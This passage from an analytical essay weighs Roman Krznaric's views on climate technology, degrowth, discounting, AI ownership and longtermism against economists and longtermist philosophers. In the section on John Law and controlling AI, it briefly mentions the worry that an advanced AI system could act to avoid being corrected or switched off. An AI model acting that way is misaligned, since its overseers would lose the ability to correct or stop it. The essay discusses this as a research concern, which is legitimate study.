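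A broader faith in technology is associated with less action on climate change. In a survey of more than 9,000 academics in 115 countries, led by Fabian Dablander of the London School of Economics, those who expected technology to solve the climate crisis were 23 per cent less likely to sign petitions or join demonstrations than their more sceptical colleagues. Daily Baltic's *Tech-optimistic scientists are less likely to act on climate* (2026) reports that they were also 18 per cent less likely to make big changes such as flying less. This fits Krznaric's account, but it does not show whether the optimism came before the inaction. The optimists were more often on the political right, and scientists who like flying have a motive to believe that aircraft will become cleaner.

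### Economic and technological revolution

Krznaric instead proposes an economic revolution in which societies give up their "addiction to GDP growth", reuse materials in a circular economy and decarbonise. One objection is that decarbonising requires technology, some of which has worked very well. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that between 2010 and 2024 the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent, and the cost of battery storage projects by 93 per cent.

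Solar panels do not refute Krznaric's case against geoengineering, because they can be tested on a small scale and reversed, and geoengineering cannot. An engineer can put a panel on one roof, see what goes wrong and take it down again. This difference gives him a principled way to be sceptical of some technologies and not others. Solar panels do, however, count against his preference for changing the economy over changing technology.

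Krznaric's remedy is also unproven, an objection the climate scientist Kevin Anderson sets out fairly in *Technological Optimism and the Unspoken Abandonment of Paris* (2026). Few countries have deliberately tried to do without growth, and past falls in consumption have mostly come with economic disruption or political upheaval. A reviewer on Oxfam's development blog also asks who the "we" in Krznaric's plans are, how they would take power and what would happen if they disagreed. But the remedy can be tried in one city first, and other cities can decline to copy it if it fails. Krznaric points to Amsterdam, which adopted Kate Raworth's doughnut model for its recovery from COVID-19 and aims for a fully circular economy by 2050.

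Anderson thinks rapid deployment of clean technology is essential but no longer enough. To stay below 2°C, he argues, emissions would have to fall faster than they did at the height of the pandemic, year after year. He wants the largest changes to come from the rich, since wealthier British households use four or five times as much energy as poorer ones. Marcos (2025), in *Tech Won't Save Us*, similarly objects that electric cars reduce emissions but leave cities built around driving.

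The dispute is largely about how quickly economies can cut emissions while they grow. In 2023 Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel looked at 36 rich countries and found 11 where GDP rose while emissions, including those from imported goods, fell between 2013 and 2019. At the rates they had achieved, those 11 would take over 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 per cent. They would emit 27 times their fair share of the remaining global carbon budget for a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

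More optimistic researchers point to the trend. The Global Carbon Project, an international team that tracks emissions, reported in 2025 that 35 countries had cut their fossil fuel emissions while their economies grew over the past decade, twice as many as in the decade before. In December 2025 the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, found that countries making up 92 per cent of the world economy had weakened the link between growth and emissions, including some where emissions still rose but more slowly than GDP. The Global Carbon Project expected global fossil fuel emissions to reach a record 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025.

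Both sides can be right about the figures, because growth is compatible with falling emissions and emissions have not fallen nearly fast enough. But ending growth would not by itself close the gap. Suppose emissions must fall by 7 per cent a year. If GDP grows by 2 per cent a year, emissions per pound of GDP must fall by about 8.8 per cent a year (0.93 / 1.02 ≈ 0.912). If GDP stands still, they must fall by 7 per cent. Ending growth would therefore make the required annual fall in emissions per pound about a fifth smaller, and cleaner technology and different kinds of consumption would have to achieve the rest.

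Krznaric's case against growth is stronger for materials than for carbon. The world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and now extracts more than 100 billion a year, and no substitute comparable to solar panels has appeared for sand, metal ores or timber.

### Discounting and the wealth of later generations

Economists often justify discounting by expecting later generations to be richer and better equipped, so the calculation includes a kind of techno-fix. To find what a future sum is worth today, an economist divides it by (1 + r) once for each year, where r is the discount rate. At 3.5 per cent, a benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth £1,000,000 / 1.035¹⁰⁰, or about £32,000, compared with about £370,000 at 1 per cent.

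The British Treasury's standard discount rate is 3.5 per cent. The University of Birmingham's *Cheapening Tomorrow* breaks it into three parts: 2 per cent because people will be richer, 1 per cent mainly for the risk of catastrophe, and 0.5 per cent for plain impatience. Removing them in turn shows how much each one lowers the value placed on future costs and benefits.

| Reasons for discounting | Rate | Value today of £1 million in 100 years |
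|---|---|---|
| Growth, catastrophe and impatience | 3.5% | £32,000 |
| Catastrophe and impatience | 1.5% | £226,000 |
| Catastrophe only | 1% | £370,000 |

The expectation that our descendants will be richer therefore shrinks the benefit to about a seventh of what it would otherwise be.

Krznaric calls discounting "a weapon of intergenerational oppression" in his book, as quoted in the RIBA Journal. He says governments rarely back projects with distant rewards because benefits more than about 50 years away become negligible. This somewhat exaggerates the effect. At 3.5 per cent, £1 million in 50 years is worth about £179,000 today. The Treasury has also long used lower rates for the distant future, which raise the present value of £1 million in 100 years from £32,000 to about £51,000.

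He also quotes the economist Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1928 that discounting later generations' welfare was "ethically indefensible". Ramsey was objecting to the idea that a person's happiness counts for less because it comes later. He accepted that an extra pound does less good to someone who is already rich, and the Skoll Centre's *Re-evaluating Investment Risk & Return* explains that his own approach discounted future consumption for that reason. His objection therefore applies to the 0.5 per cent for impatience but not to the 2 per cent for rising wealth.

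William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, defends higher discount rates by pointing to other uses for the money. At 6 per cent, one of the rates he has used, $1 trillion of climate damage in a century counts as only about $2.5 billion today, according to a lecture by the historian Martin Daunton (2021). Nordhaus denies that this is selfish. If £32,000 invested at 3.5 per cent grows to £1 million in a century, then spending more than £32,000 now to prevent £1 million of damage leaves our descendants with less than if we had invested the money for them.

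This works only if somebody invests the money and hands it on. If we skip the sea wall and spend the savings on ourselves, our descendants get neither the wall nor the fund. The argument also assumes that money can make up for the loss, and Krznaric's point about the Greenland ice sheet applies to that assumption.

Economists can partly address his objection. Warming that made later generations poorer would reduce the 2 per cent allowed for growth, and could turn it negative. Economists can also treat nature as more valuable as it becomes scarcer. If a forest's value rises by 2 per cent a year, that offsets more than half of a 3.5 per cent discount rate. Fixed limits on damage, such as Daly's rules, protect better than any discount rate against losses that no payment could make good.

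## Advanced AI and the disagreement with longtermism

Krznaric sees discounting as part of a wider habit of treating the future as empty. Britain colonised Australia under the doctrine of *terra nullius*, which held that the continent was nobody's land. Krznaric told the FUTURES Podcast that we now treat the future as *tempus nullius*, nobody's time, and use it as a dumping ground for ecological damage, nuclear waste and technological risk. AI is one of the technological risks he has in mind.

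### What Krznaric has said about AI

AI was a minor theme for Krznaric in 2020. His essay for the Long Now Foundation mentions it once, giving lethal autonomous weapons controlled by AI as an example of a danger that calls for long-term thinking. He also told the interviewer Caspar Henderson that threats from AI, like the climate crisis, pandemics and wealth inequality, needed longer-term thinking.

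By 2024 Krznaric was giving AI its own chapter, "Keeping the Machines Under Control", in *History for Tomorrow*. He looks to the origins of capitalism for ideas about controlling AI, and the publisher's description, Penguin's *History for Tomorrow* (2024), specifies financial capitalism. *'History for Tomorrow' by Roman Krznaric* (2025), a review on the Australian history blog The Resident Judge of Port Phillip, says that financial capitalism and AI are both human creations without feelings of their own, and that both grow into a vast "supersystem" in which trouble in one part spreads to the rest. With AI, the trouble could be fake information, mass unemployment or military use.

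Krznaric's historical cases are the Dutch East India Company and the schemes of John Law. The Dutch company, founded in 1602, raised money by selling shares that investors could trade in Amsterdam, and its charter let it wage war and make treaties in Asia. Law was a Scottish financier who opened a bank in Paris in 1716. His company then took over France's trade with Louisiana, much of its tax collection and its public debt. His bank printed the money that people used to buy the company's shares. The share price rose from about 500 livres to about 10,000 during 1719, then collapsed in 1720 along with the paper currency.

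Law's scheme illustrates contagion well, because he had tied money, debt and trade so closely that they failed together. It is less helpful for understanding control, because the French government could dismiss Law, and his company could resist only through the people who worked for it. Many AI researchers worry about a system that could itself act to avoid being corrected or switched off. It would not need feelings to do this, just as a chess program does not need them to defend its king.

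Krznaric suggests a remedy based on the co-operative movement and mutual aid societies, which spread ownership among many people. The best-known early co-operative, a shop the Rochdale Pioneers opened in Lancashire in 1844, gave each member one vote and shared the profits among its customers. He admits that changing who owns the AI industry would be hard. The Great Simplification's 2024 podcast *History for Tomorrow* also covered the co-operatives of Emilia-Romagna in northern Italy and steward-owned companies, where the people who hold the controlling votes cannot sell them for profit.

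In 2026 Krznaric was still concerned about who gains from AI. In Ara's *It is very difficult to build collective movements without direct, face-to-face contact* (2026), he said we cannot wait for AI to take care of inequality. If it does create wealth, he asked, who will make sure that those who accumulate it share it fairly? "They certainly won't," he answered. He admires the trade unions of the 19th century, whose members risked prison or death to stand up to factory owners. In that interview he did not discuss superintelligence or alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

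### Whether changing the owner makes AI controllable

Someone who owns a machine may still be unable to control it, as the Soviet state was with the reactor at Chernobyl. If engineers do not know how to make an advanced AI system reliably follow instructions, a co-operative that trains one will have the same problem as a corporation.

The Dutch East India Company is also an awkward precedent for public ownership. The Dutch state nationalised it in 1796 and later took over its territories. From 1830, colonial officials forced peasants in Java to grow coffee, sugar and indigo for export. Public ownership changed who received the profits, but the Javanese still had no say.

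Ownership does affect incentives, though. A company that must repay investors has a reason to release a system before a rival does, and to keep quiet about its faults. Owners who did not need the profit could delay the release. Breaking up the largest companies might speed up the race by creating more competitors. Taking them into public ownership would reduce the commercial pressure, but would do little about the danger Krznaric named in 2020, because governments are the main buyers of autonomous weapons.

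Co-operatives would also have to raise enough money to build the most capable systems. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 but set up a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed more capital than it could raise from donations. The Berkman Klein Center's *Cooperative AI* (2025) introduces a report by Trebor Scholz and Stefano Tortorici, who agree with Krznaric that the struggle over AI has to go beyond ethical guidelines to ownership and governance. Yet *Cooperative AI* also warns that many co-operatives began as challenges to capitalism and then adopted its logic or faded away. Its example is Mondragon, the Basque network of worker co-operatives, which now runs factories abroad where most workers are not members.

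Krznaric's distrust of technological solutions extends to solutions for "overzealous artificial intelligence", according to RNZ's *How you can use the past to navigate the present* (2024). This distrust causes more difficulty with AI than with the climate, where the alternative is to emit less. The alternative for AI would be to build less of it, or to stop at some level of ability. But if people keep building more capable systems, somebody has to solve the technical problem of controlling them, and social reform can't replace that solution.

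Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also emphasise institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They want institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence. Their approach helps regardless of who owns the AI systems, since a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker's software came from a corporation or a co-operative. It works less well if a single failure could be unrecoverable.

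In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). Such limits address control more directly than Krznaric's reforms do, but his question about ownership still applies because the companies that profit from passing a limit would negotiate where to set it.

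Krznaric would probably want citizens to decide. On the FUTURES Podcast, he objected to handing long-term decisions to experts, noting that former investment bankers made up more than half of the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates. He prefers citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot and don't have to worry about elections. An assembly could reasonably decide how much risk the public should accept from AI, but it would still depend on experts, many of whom work for AI companies, to estimate that risk.

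### Data centres and the one-planet test

Krznaric also asks whether a technology is consistent with one-planet thriving. He does not work through this test for AI, but electricity use is an obvious place to start. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase.

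Generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity emits about 450 grams of carbon dioxide on average worldwide. At that rate, data centres accounted for about 220 million tonnes in 2025, or 0.6 per cent of the world's fossil fuel emissions, and would account for about 450 million tonnes in 2030, or less if the new electricity supply is cleaner than average.

This is a small share, but it is growing while emissions need to fall quickly. Daly's rule on waste applies to the total, so it doesn't determine which industries should shrink to make room for AI. To decide that, Krznaric would have to ask what the electricity is for and who benefits. Electricity for a model that helped to design better batteries would be easier to justify than electricity for one that wrote advertisements.

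The one-planet test also does not cover loss of control over AI, the danger that worries many AI researchers most. A data centre that ran entirely on sunlight and reused all its materials could pass the test and still house a system that nobody could control.

### What follows from counting future people

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosophers Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill developed it at Oxford. Krznaric uses the word more loosely. On the FUTURES Podcast he applied "long-termism" to long-term thinking in general, and called Gus Levy's long-term greed "a very narrow form" of it. He was not criticising the philosophers, so working out the disagreement requires comparing his arguments with theirs.

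Krznaric and longtermists both count future people. In his Long Now Foundation essay, Krznaric cites an estimate by the writer Richard Fisher that 6.75 trillion people will be born over the next 50,000 years if births continue at this century's rate of 135 million a year. About 100 billion people lived and died in the previous 50,000 years. If extinction would prevent all 6.75 trillion births, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 6.75 million expected lives.

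Greaves and MacAskill give much larger numbers in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They estimate 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species. This is about 15 times Krznaric's figure, mainly because it covers a period 20 times as long. Settling the Solar System would raise the number to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶. They use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, to allow for how unlikely such futures may be.

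They then ask how many lives a donation would save on average by making extinction, or something equally bad, less likely. For AI, they assume that the chance of such a catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would cut that risk by at least 1 per cent of its size. Every $100 would reduce the risk by about one in a trillion. The table compares this with preventing pandemics and with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000. The last column applies their assumptions to Krznaric's figure.

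| Use of $100 | Lives saved, main estimate (10²⁴) | Lives saved, Earth only (10¹⁴) | Lives saved, Krznaric's figure (6.75 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing AI risk | 1 trillion | 100 | 7 |
| Preventing extinction by pandemic | 200 million | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Mosquito nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Assuming that humanity never settles space greatly reduces the value of preventing pandemics relative to buying nets. Preventing pandemics is far better on the main estimate, and about equal on the Earth-only estimate. On Krznaric's figure, nets are far better, though the calculation leaves out the people whom better health systems would save from ordinary outbreaks. Work on AI ranks first in every column. Krznaric could therefore reject all hope of settling the galaxy, and his own population figure would still make AI risk an urgent priority.

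He would first have to accept the assumptions about what money can do, which are little more than guesses. If $1 billion reduced the risk from AI by a thousandth as much as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, the nets would be the better buy on his figure. Nobody has a good way to measure which estimate is nearer the truth.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that surviving this century is worth less if the next one is just as dangerous. If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 every century, humanity would last about six more centuries on average. At 135 million births a year, that means roughly 81 billion people, so reducing this century's risk by one in a million would be worth about 81,000 lives instead of 6.75 million. Longtermists usually answer that the present danger is unusual and will fall if humanity gets through it, and their very large numbers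 depend on this being true.

### Where Krznaric and the longtermists part

Krznaric and the longtermists are closer on caution about AI than their reputations suggest. In 2003 Nick Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years in settling space. By that calculation, waiting a few decades to build a dangerous system safely would sacrifice almost nothing. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill also worries that whoever controls advanced AI could lock in their own values for a very long time. Krznaric has a similar concern about ownership, although he pays more attention to who gets the money.

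Ord's plan for humanity resembles Krznaric's base camp. In *The Precipice*, he wants us first to reach a position where existential risk is low and stays low, and only then to decide what to do with the future. But he and Krznaric rank the threats differently. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change, while Krznaric puts the ecological crisis first. They differ partly because they are measuring different things, since climate change could ruin hundreds of millions of lives without threatening the survival of the species.

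Krznaric and MacAskill also disagree about growth. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber halfway up a cliff without a rope, who would only tire by staying still and is safest continuing to the top. He fears that if technological progress stalled, humanity would remain able to destroy itself but unable to protect itself. Krznaric thinks growth itself is damaging the planet humanity depends on. However, MacAskill's argument is more about technological progress than rising consumption, and a society that stopped consuming more could still pay for research into vaccines or AI safety.

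Krznaric differs more deeply from Greaves and MacAskill in his method of moral reasoning. Greaves and MacAskill multiply the size of a benefit by its probability, so a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people can outweigh a near certainty of saving a few. Krznaric uses the 6.75 trillion to argue that we cannot ignore future people, an argument he calls "one approach", rooted in utilitarian philosophy, but he does not multiply the number by a probability. He bases what we owe those people on the Golden Rule and on the claim that we have no right to impose certain dangers. He therefore avoids betting everything on a tiny probability, but he has no way to choose between two serious risks when there is only enough money to tackle one.

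Krznaric cares about justice, which can't be measured by counting people. He describes Black Lives Matter as a movement of time rebels because its members are trying to stop the injustices of slavery from passing to another generation. Two futures could contain the same number of equally happy people but differ in whether some of them inherited their advantages from a crime. Longtermists can take this difference into account, but the calculations in the table leave it out.

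### Alice Crary's critique

The philosopher Alice Crary takes the point about justice much further in *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023). She argues that longtermists try to judge the world from an abstract standpoint outside it, and so lose sight of the particular relationships and histories that show us what is wrong. In her view, this leads them to treat present suffering as minor compared with the vast future, and to neglect the economic system that produces both the suffering and the ecological crisis. She also thinks longtermism is comfortable for the rich because it directs donors towards speculative technological dangers.

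Krznaric shares her suspicion of the rich and her interest in changing the system. Her first objection applies more to him, because his argument from 6.75 trillion unborn strangers is also fairly abstract. His advice to fall in love with a river or a meadow may be partly an attempt to make up for that abstractness.

In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018), Brian Berkey had already answered a similar objection to effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew. He argued that its principles require people to work for systemic change wherever that would do the most good. A longtermist can say the same, and can add that an idea's popularity with billionaires does not make it false. This works as a defence of the principle but is less convincing about practice. The benefits of a political movement are hard to estimate in advance, so anyone who ranks projects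 by expected value will be tempted to prefer those whose benefits are easier to quantify.

This affects how each side explains the abolition of slavery. MacAskill treats abolition as a leading example of how people can improve the long-term future, and gives much of the credit to a small group of Quakers who changed their society's values. In *The disruption nexus*, an essay based on his 2024 book, Krznaric says meetings and pamphlets were not enough. He says the turning point came in Jamaica in 1831, when more than 20,000 enslaved people rebelled and set fire to over 200 plantations, convincing the British establishment that it might lose the colony.

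Krznaric concludes from cases like this that rapid change is most likely when a crisis, a disruptive movement and new ideas come together. He includes "AI risk" in his list of current threats but applies the model mainly to the climate. If the model also holds for AI, technical papers and private advice to governments will probably achieve little without public pressure. Waiting for a crisis is more dangerous with AI, however. The Dutch built their great flood defences after the sea killed almost 2,000 people in 1953, but nobody could organise anything after an AI catastrophe of the kind Ord fears. Krznaric says that prevention is the only safe option for the climate, and that movements can create a sense of crisis before the worst happens. Movements concerned with AI would have to do this by drawing attention to smaller failures and experts' warnings.
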